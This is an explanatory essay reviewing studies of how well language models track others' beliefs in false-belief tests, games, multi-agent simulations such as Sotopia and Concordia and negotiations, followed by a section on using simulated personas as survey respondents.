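Ullman had assumed that the alterations would not trouble anyone with a theory of mind. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues checked this in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), which compared 1,907 people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Both people and models made almost no errors on ordinary false-belief stories, even new ones. The GPT models again did badly on alterations like Ullman's, but the 757 people who tried them also failed on half of the alterations. Perhaps some of these people recognised a familiar kind of puzzle and stopped reading carefully, which is roughly what critics suspect of the models.

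The same study shows that a single score can be misleading. In one story, Lisa tells her friend Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and the reader has to say whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not make this clear, which the researchers marked as wrong. When they asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It had apparently made the inference but avoided committing to it. Llama 2 scored better than people on the original question, but follow-up tests suggested that it simply tended to answer that people didn't know things.

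### What a right answer leaves open

Kosinski argued that if a model passes the tests we use on children, either it has a theory of mind or the tests are no good for children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman reject both options in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). They imagine an engineer who hears about the mirror test, in which a child with a red dot on their forehead shows self-recognition by touching their forehead rather than the mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its camera detects a red dot. The robot passes without recognising itself, but the test is still good for children.

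Some argue that researchers disagree about whether language models can tell what others believe largely because they mean different things by it. Some mean that a model gives the answers people give, and others mean that it arrives at them by the same kind of computation. A model could pass many false-belief tasks with a rule such as "whoever left the room will look in the original place". Kosinski had an assistant write new stories, so a model could not have memorized them word for word, but it could still have used a rule like this because the plots were old. In a letter about Kosinski's study, *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025), Pang, Pang and colleagues ask researchers to rule out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, as biologists do when they test animals.

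For someone who only wants a simulation to give realistic answers, how the model computes them matters less if the simulated situations resemble those it was tested on, but it matters a great deal if they differ.

False-belief stories have also been among the easier tests for models. On *ToMBench* (2024), which includes several kinds of task, GPT-4 scored about 10 percentage points below people overall but above them on false beliefs. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task. The best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, got more than 80% right, and scores were near the maximum on most questions from older kinds of task. But on questions about what another person perceives, the median score was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, which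 may have hurt them most on questions about another person's viewpoint.

A model can also answer a question about one belief correctly while getting another belief in the same story wrong. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob leaves. A model may correctly answer that Bob will look in the box, but also state that Bob believes Alice believes the ball is in the basket, which Bob has no reason to think. When the researchers had models list all the relevant beliefs in 895 stories, the best score was 62 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and superfluous beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, so some of the shortfall could be because the models made different choices about which beliefs to list.

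All these tests require a model to describe somebody's beliefs. A model simulating a person must also act on those beliefs, and it may fail to do so even if it can describe them. In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), for example, GPT-4o-mini often chose the wrong action inside a simulation.

### A game of Tell, Ask and Pass

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game in which a model must act on beliefs rather than just describe them. The model is player A, B is its teammate, and C and D are opponents. The players start in a room with a bag, a box and a basket. Players in the room see everything that happens there, while those outside know only who enters and leaves. At the end of each story, the prompt names a player who must say what is in one of the containers. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, A can Pass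 without penalty, or give up half a point to Tell any player what a container holds or Ask any player about it.

Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves. D then moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. If B has to say what is in the bag, B will say "an apple", so A should spend half a point to tell B about the ball. If B had stayed, A should pass.

The game has four conditions, each of which tests a different ability:

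| Condition | Who must answer | When A should act | When A should pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self Knowledge | A | A left while others stayed, so the contents may have changed (Ask B) | A saw everything |
| Teammate Knowledge | B | B left, and the contents then changed (Tell B) | B saw everything |
| True vs False Belief | B | B left, and the contents then changed (Tell B) | B left, but the container still holds what B last saw in it |
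| Teammate vs Opponent | Anyone | The teammate has or needs the information (Ask or Tell) | Only an opponent has or needs it |

Lying to an opponent also counted as correct when the opponent had to answer and A knew the contents. A model that always chose the same one of the two plausible actions would score 50% in each condition. Ackerman searched 4.6 trillion tokens of public training text for distinctive phrases from the game and found few or none, so models are unlikely to have seen the game before.

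Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, some of them both with and without written reasoning. Ackerman reports that when models had to choose an action immediately, without written reasoning, those released before GPT-5 (August 2025) did no better than chance, while the newest ones matched or exceeded the human players at judging what others knew and believed.

The scores of individual models do not all fit this summary. GPT-4o (2024) scored 90% on Teammate Knowledge. Of seven relatively capable models that Ackerman examined more closely, only GPT-5.2-chat did well on True vs False Belief, with 98%. The other six scored between 53% and 63%.

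A simple rule could explain the difference between the two conditions. In Teammate Knowledge, A should tell B whenever B has left the room and pass whenever B has stayed, so A can get everything right without considering what B believes. In True vs False Belief, B has always left, so this rule doesn't help. This makes True vs False Belief the more convincing test, and most of the seven models failed it.

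### Failing to notice one's own ignorance

Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance on Self Knowledge, and newer models did no better than older ones. In one story, C puts an apple in the box, A leaves, and A will have to say what is in the box. The other three players stay in the room and could have moved the apple. When given this story, GPT-5 passed.

I don't think this was clearly a mistake. Asking B guarantees half a point, because the right answer earns one point and asking deducts half. Passing earns a whole point if the apple is still there, so it is the better choice if that is more than 50% likely. Ackerman chose the point values arbitrarily, and a sensible player might bet that nobody had touched the apple.

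Ackerman also ran a version that avoids this problem by keeping the stories but replacing the choice of action with one-word questions. Six of the seven models gave usable answers. They were right 99.7% of the time about which object B wrongly expected and 95% of the time about whether B knew the contents for certain, but only 61.5% of the time about whether A, the player they were representing, knew for certain. So the models do have this weakness, even if the game's scoring exaggerates it.

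This version also provides the clearest evidence of a gap between describing a belief and acting on it. Models that almost always named B's false belief correctly averaged only 64% when they had to act in True vs False Belief, but the two results cover different stories. Ackerman asked what B believed only when that belief was false, whereas most of the wrong actions were telling B something B already believed. The models may do this because they were trained to be helpful assistants, not because they fail to work out what B believes.

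Another test is evidence against helpfulness as the whole explanation. When Ackerman replaced each story with a list of what every player knew or believed, the models' average rose from 64% to 97% on True vs False Belief and from 53% to 92% on Self Knowledge. So the models could keep quiet and pay for information when they didn't have to work out the players' beliefs from a story.

Written reasoning lets a model produce such a list itself. With reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect in all four conditions. In one story, B sees an orange go into the bag and then leaves, and nobody touches the orange afterwards. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 spent half a point to tell B about the orange. With reasoning, it wrote out what B had seen, concluded that B already knew, and passed. On Self Knowledge, models did better when their reasoning referred to the player as "I" rather than "you",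 although those that used "I" very heavily often just repeated that they knew the answer.

Reasoning also made models better at lying to opponents. The latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the study lied less than their predecessors, possibly because of how their developers trained their character.

### Do the models keep track of beliefs?

To find out what the successful models were doing, Ackerman made the stories harder by adding either events that changed nobody's knowledge or changes in what a player knew or believed. For instance, someone might move an object and then put it back while B is outside, so that B's belief becomes false and then true again. Ackerman compared stories of the second kind with stories that had as many events but fewer such changes.

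When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, adding irrelevant events to a story made little consistent difference to their accuracy, but adding changes in what players knew or believed lowered it. So the models were probably not just confused by long stories. We would expect this pattern if a model updates some record of each player's beliefs and has limited room for it, much as people have limited working memory.

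A similar pattern could also come from a shortcut, such as telling B something whenever anyone had touched the container after B left. A player using that rule would be right in many stories but wrong when the object had been put back in its place. Ackerman calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right. With written reasoning, extra changes also lowered accuracy on other players' beliefs, but not on Self Knowledge, so models may reach the right answer on Self Knowledge in some other way.

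### What ten human players can show

Ackerman recruited the ten human players through online chat groups about AI alignment and paid them $30 an hour. Each played 26 scenarios once. They did well in all four conditions, which is good evidence that people can understand the rules and recognise the right answers. Ackerman uses the human players only to establish this, and suspects that they were more intelligent and attentive than average.

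The sample is too small for close comparisons. True vs False Belief has six scenarios, so ten people give 60 answers. If 54 of these were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 80% to 95%, and the true uncertainty would be larger because answers from the same person are not independent. "Human-level" here means as good as ten careful players who are interested in AI. Ordinary people might make many more mistakes, as they did on Strachan and colleagues' altered stories. If so, a model with near-perfect scores would be a poor simulation of most people.

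### Other games from 2026

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests personas directly. Two copies of a model each play a person with a given profession, such as a tailor and a surgeon. They see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and win if they pick the same one without communicating. If both know the other's profession, they should pick "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows, they should pick "scalpel", since the surgeon can't know that the other player is a tailor. If neither knows, the researchers expect "bicycle", which is unrelated to either profession.

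Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) picked the expected word nearly every time in the first two situations. When just one player knew the other's profession, most of the other 13 models, many of them small, did so only 20% to 30% of the time. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word 6% of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless prompted to consider what the other player knew. The usual mistake was egocentric projection, attributing one's own knowledge or preferences to another person. For example, the surgeon picked "scalpel" as if everyone were a surgeon.

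That mistake is worrying for simulations, where personas constantly meet others who know different things. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro had also written the scenarios, so its choice of a word to suit both professions was bound to match the answer key. The researchers have not yet tested people, and many might also fail to settle on "bicycle".

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, had models create beliefs in others. To make Olivia believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby, a model might let her see it in the kitchen, send her away and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to do better than the human participants. The 40 participants had first passed two simple versions of the task, and they used a drag-and-drop display instead of text. Their success depended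 less on the setting, such as a hotel or a military base, than any model's did.

The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. On tasks with false beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of succeeding by acting were about an eighth of its odds of answering the questions correctly. For GPT-5 they found no clear difference. The gap between answering questions and acting seems to depend on the model, and it may well have narrowed further since.

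A third study, *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), had people and models play an employee who decides in each of 150 rounds whether to work or shirk, while a computer-controlled employer decides whether to inspect. The employer's program responded to the employee's choices and anticipated how the employee would react to its own. GPT-5 earned about as much as the 67 human players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, it adjusted to opponents of varying sophistication and did better than 184 people.

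Older models scored much higher when the prompt told them to predict the employer's choice first. GPT-4.1's average rose from 18.5 points a round to 27.8, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rose from 14.2 to 22.4. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choice better than chance, but Gemini 2.0 Flash predicted it worse than chance. Success in a game like this is therefore not enough to show that a model understands its opponent.

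### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can also look for beliefs in a model's internal numbers. They record these numbers while the model processes a story, then train a small program, called a probe, to predict what a character believes from them. If the probe works on new stories, the numbers must contain information related to the belief. Ackerman cites a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues in which probes could identify belief states. Hu and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Jamali and colleagues, who found that models' embeddings contained information about whether a belief was true or false. The Jamali study took its stories from experiments that recorded single neurons in people.

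These findings fit the idea that models represent beliefs, but a probe may instead detect something that correlates with a false belief, such as a character having left the room. The model may also not use the information the probe finds. A stronger test is to change the internal values the probe reads and see whether the model's prediction about the character changes accordingly.

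## Whether simulated agents act on what others believe

Most of the tests described so far were puzzles or games designed to measure theory of mind. Agents in a simulated society need the same ability all the time. For example, a researcher might simulate a company to study how a rumour of layoffs spreads. If agents who never heard the rumour start looking for other jobs, their conversations may still read well, but the researcher can't learn from them how rumours spread.

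A convincing transcript can hide such mistakes, so it helps to start with how the software produces the dialogue. In some simulations, the characters have no private knowledge.

### One writer or several

A researcher can have a model write a whole conversation at once from a prompt that contains both characters' descriptions, goals and secrets. Alternatively, each character can be a separate agent. The software then runs the model once per turn, with a prompt that contains only what the speaking character knows.

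Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, compared these methods using Sotopia, a collection of 90 social scenarios in which two characters each have a private goal. They also tried a mixture, in which separate agents took turns but could see each other's goals and secrets. They ran 450 conversations with each method and model, and GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10 how well the characters achieved their goals:

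| Method | GPT-3.5 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| One writer | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Separate agents who see everything | 7.45 | 8.30 |
| Separate agents with private knowledge | 6.95 | 7.49 |

For Mixtral, nearly all of the gap between the top and bottom rows came from private knowledge. For GPT-3.5, about two thirds of the gap remained when the agents could see everything, so writing one turn at a time evidently contributed to it too.

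When one model writes both sides of a conversation, it can let a character use information that only the other character should have. In one scenario, Donovan and Benjamin meet at a party and try to find out whether they have a mutual friend. Each has a list of five friends, and only Jacob is on both. When one model wrote both parts, Donovan asked almost immediately whether Benjamin knew Jacob. In scenarios of this kind, the mutual friend's name first came up 13% of the way through the conversation on average, compared with 39% for separate agents with private lists.

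The choice of method mattered even more when the characters haggled over the price of second-hand goods. They reached a deal 94% of the time when one model wrote both characters and 30% of the time when they were separate agents. A researcher studying bargaining would draw nearly opposite conclusions from the two methods, and it is hard to say which figure is closer to real haggling because Zhou and colleagues had no human comparison for these scenarios.

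Human judges found the conversations by a single writer more natural, even though that procedure is less realistic. Zhou and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 on such conversations and had it play separate agents again. The agents now sounded as natural as the single-writer conversations and closed 93% of their deals, but they hardly improved at cooperative tasks such as finding the mutual friend. They had apparently learned to be agreeable, but they couldn't learn to guess a name they couldn't see.

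Published descriptions often omit which method the researchers used. Zhou and colleagues had to read Smallville's code to learn that an early version wrote both sides of a conversation at once and a later one did not. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) argues more broadly that many behaviours that seem to emerge in simulated societies are artefacts of the method.

### Concordia and its game master

Concordia is a free software library for building simulations out of separate agents, which Google DeepMind released in 2023. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. Its design is based on tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, in which players say what their characters try to do and a game master tells them what happens.

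In Concordia, a language model usually plays the game master as well as the characters. An agent might output "Alex makes breakfast". The game master checks whether this is possible, writes a sentence about what happened, and sends each agent a description of what it can observe. The game master also tracks any quantities the researcher cares about. In an economic simulation, for example, it can stop agents from spending more than they have.

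Each agent has its own memory, which works much like Smallville's memory stream. Before an agent acts, the software can have the model answer three questions based on that memory: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person the agent is, and what such a person does in such a situation. None of these questions is about what others know. A researcher who wants agents to consider that can add a component, a reusable piece of software that contributes its own text to the prompt.

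Each agent's memory is private, but the game master needs access to every agent's actions to determine their outcomes. The agents' knowledge therefore stays separate only as long as the game master keeps one agent's secrets out of another's observations. The game master also has to pass on everything an agent would notice.

Google DeepMind later rebuilt the library so that users can assemble the game master from interchangeable components too. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, explain that people use such software to compare AI systems, generate stories, and model real societies. These purposes can conflict. A storyteller may clear up a misunderstanding to move the plot along, while a social scientist may want to know how long it would have lasted. The United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder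 Is Now Open Source* (2026) announced a free web application for setting up Concordia simulations without writing code.

### The broken window handle

In *Doing Things with Words* (2025), Agnese Lombardi and Alessandro Lenci used Concordia to build a version of the false-belief task in which an agent has to act. Each of their 200 simulations ends with one of two characters making a remark that the other could take literally or not, such as an indirect request or a sarcastic comment. The model then has to choose the listener's most likely action from four options based on the listener's memories, without being asked what the remark means.

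In one story, the remark is "Can you open the window?" and the window has a broken handle. The five tasks differ in who knows about the handle:

| Task | Does the speaker know? | Does the listener know? | Is the listener told what the speaker knows? | Expected response from the listener |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | No | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | Try to open it |
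| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Say that the window can't be opened |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Same as in Task 1 |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Treat the remark as a real question about whether the window opens despite the broken handle |

Lombardi and Lenci ran 40 simulations of each task. The model often chose the wrong action, with no clear pattern across the tasks. Telling the listener what the speaker knew did not noticeably help. They conclude that the model did not use beliefs to interpret the remarks, and that earlier successes on false-belief tasks may reflect memorised patterns.

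The abstract attributes these results to GPT-4, but the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in November 2024. The results therefore provide little evidence about the best models of that time, let alone those of December 2026.

The window story is also a weak test of whether a model considers the speaker's beliefs. A listener could get Tasks 1 to 4 right using only its own knowledge, by saying that the handle is broken if it knows this and otherwise trying to open the window. A model that fails these tasks has a more basic problem than a poor theory of mind, perhaps in using the memories in its prompt at all. Such failures count against running simulations on GPT-4o-mini, but they are not specifically evidence about how well it tracks other people's beliefs.

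Only Task 5 requires the listener to consider what the speaker knows, and its expected response is debatable. If both people know the handle is broken, and the listener knows that the speaker knows, "Can you open the window?" might be a question, a request to try anyway, a suggestion to fetch some pliers, or a joke. Even someone who takes it as a question could sensibly answer that the handle is broken, which is the expected response to Task 3. The characters also had randomly assigned personalities, and a disagreeable listener might refuse.

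No people took the test, so there is no human comparison to show how much these ambiguities matter. Each task also had only 40 stories, so the test could easily have missed an improvement of 15 or 20 percentage points from telling the listener what the speaker knew.

Lombardi and Lenci also examined how the game master worked out the consequences of each action. GPT-4o-mini wrote the consequences and then rated how well they fitted the story, and two experts checked its ratings. No average rating exceeded 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. Some of the trouble arose because the software condenses each action into a short statement of what happened, which sometimes left out a belief needed to work out what would happen next. A stronger model might write better summaries, but it still couldn't use a belief that was missing from its prompt.

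### Pleasant negotiations and poor deals

In a negotiation, a researcher can give each side exact preferences and compute how good any deal is, which avoids the problem of debatable answers. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 160 negotiations about job offers and supply contracts. Each negotiation covered five issues, each with five possible settings, and each agent had a private table of the points every setting was worth to it.

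A smaller example shows what such an agent has to work out. Suppose an employer and a job candidate have to settle three issues:

| Issue | The candidate's preference | The employer's preference |
|---|---|---|
| Place of work | Home, worth 60 points | Office, worth 20 points |
| Holidays | Long, worth 20 points | Short, worth 60 points |
| Start date | Early, worth 20 points | Early, worth 20 points |

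If the two sides meet halfway on everything, each gets 50 points. If the candidate works from home and accepts short holidays, and they agree on an early start, each gets 80. A deal is efficient (economists say "Pareto optimal") if no other deal would give one side more points without giving the other side fewer. The halfway deal is inefficient, since the two sides together get only 100 of the 160 points available. To do better, they have to discover that they care about different things and want the same start date.

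Li and colleagues' agents were good at reaching agreement, which they did in 96.2% of the negotiations, after about six turns on average. Their deals were poor. The researchers compared them with deals picked at random from all those that both sides would have accepted:

| Measure | Agents' deals | Random acceptable deals |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Share of the available points wasted | 20.5% | 24.1% |
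| Best setting on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing | 23.4% | 24.8% |

The agents' deals wasted somewhat less than a random deal would have. The differences on the other two measures could easily be due to chance. The most striking failure was on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, because neither had to give anything up to get it right.

Efficiency is a strict standard. Each negotiation has 3,125 possible deals, and being one step off on a single issue can make a deal inefficient. The 0.7% is about one deal out of 154. The share of points wasted is a fairer measure of how badly the agents did.

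Deception explains little of the wasted points. The researchers told the agents to describe their priorities truthfully in half of the negotiations and allowed them to mislead in the other half. Agents wasted 19.5% of the points when told to be truthful and 21.6% when allowed to mislead, a difference that could be due to chance.

People make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie, who found in 1990 that negotiators tend to assume their interests conflict even where they align. Realistic simulated negotiators would therefore waste some points, but it is unclear how many, because no people negotiated these scenarios.

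Li and colleagues don't name the two families of models they used for the negotiations or the single model they used to answer later questions about them, so it's also impossible to tell how current the results are.

### Reading one's own priorities into a partner

To find out what went wrong, the researchers saved the transcripts and asked the model what each negotiator wanted. When it answered from the other negotiator's position, it identified the right top priority 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five issues. It identified the issue on which both sides agreed only 36.9% of the time. Its stated confidence was almost the same when it was wrong (0.52) as when it was right (0.54).

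These figures are hard to interpret on their own because six turns of conversation may not reveal a person's priorities, especially if that person is trying to hide them. A careful human reader may or may not do better than 51.2%.

The researchers' test for egocentric projection doesn't have this problem. They showed the model the same transcript twice, each time asking it to play an outsider with a stake in similar deals. The outsider's point table matched that of the negotiator it was asked about in one version and was the reverse in the other. The negotiator's words and offers were the same in both, so the outsider's own table should have made no difference. But the model identified the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time when the tables matched and 51.6% when they were opposed.

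Other changes to the prompt mattered less. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in an assertive tone instead of an accommodating one raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change accuracy, although the model predicted that senior negotiators would hold out for slightly more.

Guessing someone else's priorities from one's own is reasonable without other information, but the model had a whole negotiation to go on. People project too, so an accurate simulation may include some projection. Nobody showed people the same transcripts, so it isn't known whether they would project by more or less than 15 points.

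Projection can also make a simulation look better than it is. If all the personas in a simulated village want similar things, they will seem to understand one another very well, because each can guess right by assuming that the others are like itself. The weakness appears only when personas have different interests, as people do in most of the conflicts and negotiations that social scientists study. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately for characters with similar and opposed preferences.

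The study also tested second-order beliefs. Suppose the candidate cares most about working from home but talks mainly about salary, so the employer concludes that salary matters most. A perceptive candidate would realise that the employer believes this. The model predicted the partner's belief correctly 72.5% of the time, although that belief was right only 51.2% of the time. Even if the model predicted every correct belief, it must also have predicted about 44% of the mistaken ones.

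Li and colleagues conclude that agents follow what people say in a conversation much better than they work out what those people privately want. The results fit this conclusion, but at least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. One model gave all the answers, so when it predicted the partner's belief, it was predicting what the same model would answer after reading the same transcript. A model can do that fairly well just by being consistent. Using a different model for the partner's answers would show how much of the 72.5% remains.

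### What newer models change

The results of these two studies are worse than the best results in direct tests. With written reasoning, the strongest models were nearly perfect at Ackerman's game, in which a player decides whether a teammate needs to be told something. GPT-4o-mini belongs to a generation of models that mostly failed that game when they had to answer immediately, so its trouble with the window handle is unsurprising. A model from late 2026 would probably be much more accurate in the same experiment, at least on the tasks with clear answers.

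It is less clear that newer models would solve the problem with negotiations. In Ackerman's game, a player can deduce what a teammate believes from who was in the room when an object moved. In a negotiation, neither side sees the other's point table, so each has to estimate it from offers and remarks.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, tested this kind of estimation with a newer model, GPT-5.4. In their version of hide-and-seek, two players each choose one of two options at the same time, for up to 50 rounds. The seeker wins a point if the choices match, and the hider wins a point if they differ. GPT-5.4's opponent is a program that keeps estimating what GPT-5.4 will do next, so the program's belief at any moment is a known number, such as a 60% chance that GPT-5.4 will choose the first option.

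The researchers gave GPT-5.4 records of past rounds and asked it to report the program's belief. Its typical error was about 16 percentage points, compared with about 11 for always answering 50%. In a separate test with 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the better option 67% of the time when it relied on its own estimate of the program's belief and 96% of the time when the researchers told it the true belief. Ackerman found a very similar improvement after giving models a list of what each player knew. In both cases, the models could use a belief once they had it but had difficulty working it out.

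GPT-5.4 used written reasoning in these tests, so reasoning alone doesn't remove the difficulty. However, no people took part, and the program's beliefs are harder to guess than most things people need to know about each other in daily life. In the similar inspection game that Sohail and colleagues ran, GPT-5 earned about as much as human players. Agents that simulate people need to be only about as perceptive as people, which may be a lower standard than matching the known answers in these studies.

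For now, the evidence supports simulations with strong models more when an agent's knowledge follows from what it has seen or heard, as with the rumour about layoffs, than when the result depends on agents working out what others secretly want.

### Adding a record of other people's beliefs

Models do better when they are given the relevant beliefs, so an obvious remedy is to have the software track them. In *ToM-agent*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built an agent that keeps three guesses about its partner's beliefs, desires and intentions, with a confidence level for each. Before the partner speaks, the agent predicts what they will say. It then compares the prediction with the actual words, considers whether its guesses were wrong, and revises them.

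They tried this in conversations where one agent had to comfort or persuade another within ten turns. With GPT-4, the success rate rose from 43% to 55% for comforting and from 45% to 55% for persuading. If each figure comes from 100 conversations, as the description of the experiment suggests, these gains could be due to chance. A conversation also counted as a success when the simulated partner concluded that the other agent understood it, whether or not it did. When human judges compared the agent's guesses with the partner's actual beliefs, desires and intentions, most of the agent's accuracy scores were below 0.5 out of 1.

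A simpler option is to prompt a model to think about the other side. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, did this in 2,700 ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or refuses. They used six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, and measured how far the players' behaviour was from the ranges they considered typical of greedy, fair or selfless people.

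Proposers came closer to these ranges when they reasoned about the other player than when they only reasoned step by step, with a deviation score 0.16 lower. Proposers who did no explicit reasoning did almost as well, with a score 0.14 lower than those who reasoned step by step. For players deciding whether to accept an offer, thinking about both sides helped more than either alternative. Yadav and colleagues note that most differences between reasoning methods disappear in an analysis that allows for similarities between games, so the benefits are uncertain.

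Making a model state its prediction before it acts has had equally mixed results. In Xie and colleagues' game, GPT-5.4 scored 9 points more per 50-round match as the hider when it first had to write down the opponent's strategy and likely next move, but it did not clearly benefit as the seeker. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (2024) scored about 30 points less per match with the same instruction against an opponent that repeated winning choices and changed losing ones. A written prediction can make play worse if it is wrong and the model acts on it. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-agent Systems* likewise warns that adding such mechanisms does not automatically improve coordination.

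The software can also work out what each agent believes and leave only the choice of action to the language model. *BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) does this in the video game Minecraft. Each agent has a private copy of the game world that changes only when the agent sees something change. That copy contains another, which represents what the agent thinks someone else has seen, and researchers can nest as many levels as they need.

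The demonstration used the Sally and Anne story with an observer watching them both. In one version, Sally hides a diamond in the left box, then stands where she can see Anne move it to the right box. The observer's own copy of the world has the diamond in the right box. But the observer can't see where Sally is standing, so its inner copy of Sally's world still has the diamond in the left box. When GPT-4o chose an action for Sally from that inner copy, it sent her to the left box. This is the correct prediction given what the observer knows, even though the real Sally would go to the right box.

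So far, Sagara and colleagues have shown this only on a few false-belief stories. The approach should suit simulations in which agents form beliefs from what they see and hear, since the software can record who was present. It wouldn't help the job candidate and the employer much, because neither can see the other's priorities.

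## Survey answers from simulated respondents

A simulated survey sample, or silicon sample, is a set of personas that answers a questionnaire in place of people. Answering a questionnaire requires less of a persona than negotiating does, because the persona only has to answer as a certain kind of person would and has no partner to understand.

Pollsters are interested in simulated respondents because real surveys are getting harder to do. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) estimate in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans will respond to a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Gallup announced in 2026 that it was researching simulated respondents. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Morris and colleagues, who publish their tests through Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so benefits if simulations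 do badly.

### GPT-3 and the American voter

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They turned the backgrounds of thousands of respondents to the American National Election Studies, an academic survey of voters, into short first-person texts. GPT-3 (2020) then completed each text with a vote, which matched the person's actual vote about 90% of the time.

Most Americans vote for the party they identify with, so anyone who knew a person's party could have predicted most of these votes without a language model.

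Argyle and colleagues argued that a language model has many biases rather than one, because it learned from text by many kinds of people, and that a suitable description can bring out the attitudes of a particular group. They called a model's ability to do this accurately "algorithmic fidelity" and proposed four criteria for it. First, readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones. Second, they should be able to guess the persona's background from its answers. Third, the answers should follow naturally from the description in content and tone. Fourth, the relationships between people's traits, ideas and behaviour should match those in human data, a criterion they called "pattern correspondence".

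Only pattern correspondence requires a comparison with people's actual opinions. A caricature can do very well on the second criterion, because stereotyped answers make a persona's party easy to guess.

The method also deals with an obvious problem, which is that the people who write on the internet are not a representative sample of the population. The researcher takes the mix of backgrounds from a real survey or census and uses the model only for the answers:

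share giving an answer = Σ_b P(answer | b) × P(b)

Here b is a background, P(b) is the share of the population with it, and P(answer | b) is the probability that the model gives that answer for a persona with that background. Getting P(b) right does not correct errors in P(answer | b).

### From a profile to a percentage

Verasight's June 2026 test provides a good example of a modern prompt. One persona is a Black man aged 45 to 64 who lives in a metropolitan area of South Carolina. He has a high school diploma or less and a household income below $25,000. He is an independent, describes himself as very liberal, did not vote in 2024, is worse off than a year ago, and gets his political news from television. The prompt presents these details as an interview he has already given.

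The prompt then lists 16 survey questions, such as whether he approves of how Donald Trump is handling his job. It tells the model to reason from his party and ideology to his likely views, considering his other characteristics, and to give a probability for each possible answer.

It also gives the model "don't know" rates of 2% to 5% for familiar questions, such as presidential approval, and 18% to 35% for obscure policies. So the researchers supplied part of the result. They could do this sensibly because they know a lot about polls, but someone simulating answers to an unfamiliar question would have to guess.

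To get a percentage, the software averages the personas' probabilities. It gives more weight to personas from groups that the sample under-represents, as pollsters do with real respondents. Here is an example with three personas and invented numbers:

| Persona | Weight | Probability of approving | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired nurse | 1.2 | 10% | Disapprove |
| Bond trader | 0.8 | 60% | Approve |
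| Farmer | 1.0 | 80% | Approve |

The weighted average of the probabilities is (1.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% + 1.0 × 80%) / 3 = 47%. Many studies instead have the model give one answer per persona and count the answers. If each persona gives its most likely answer, 60% approve after weighting. The two methods give different results on whether most people approve, even though the model has the same information about the three personas in both cases.

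### How close simulated polls come

The Pew Research Center, which runs some of the best-known surveys in the United States, published its own test of simulated respondents in September 2026. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that the simulated respondents estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

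The same team's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that the simulated respondents also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. If three quarters of the public support a policy but a simulated poll shows nearly everyone supporting it, the second error could badly mislead a government into thinking it has no opposition to worry about.

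Pew Research Center isn't neutral either, because it interviews only real people and objects to replacing them with AI on ethical as well as scientific grounds.

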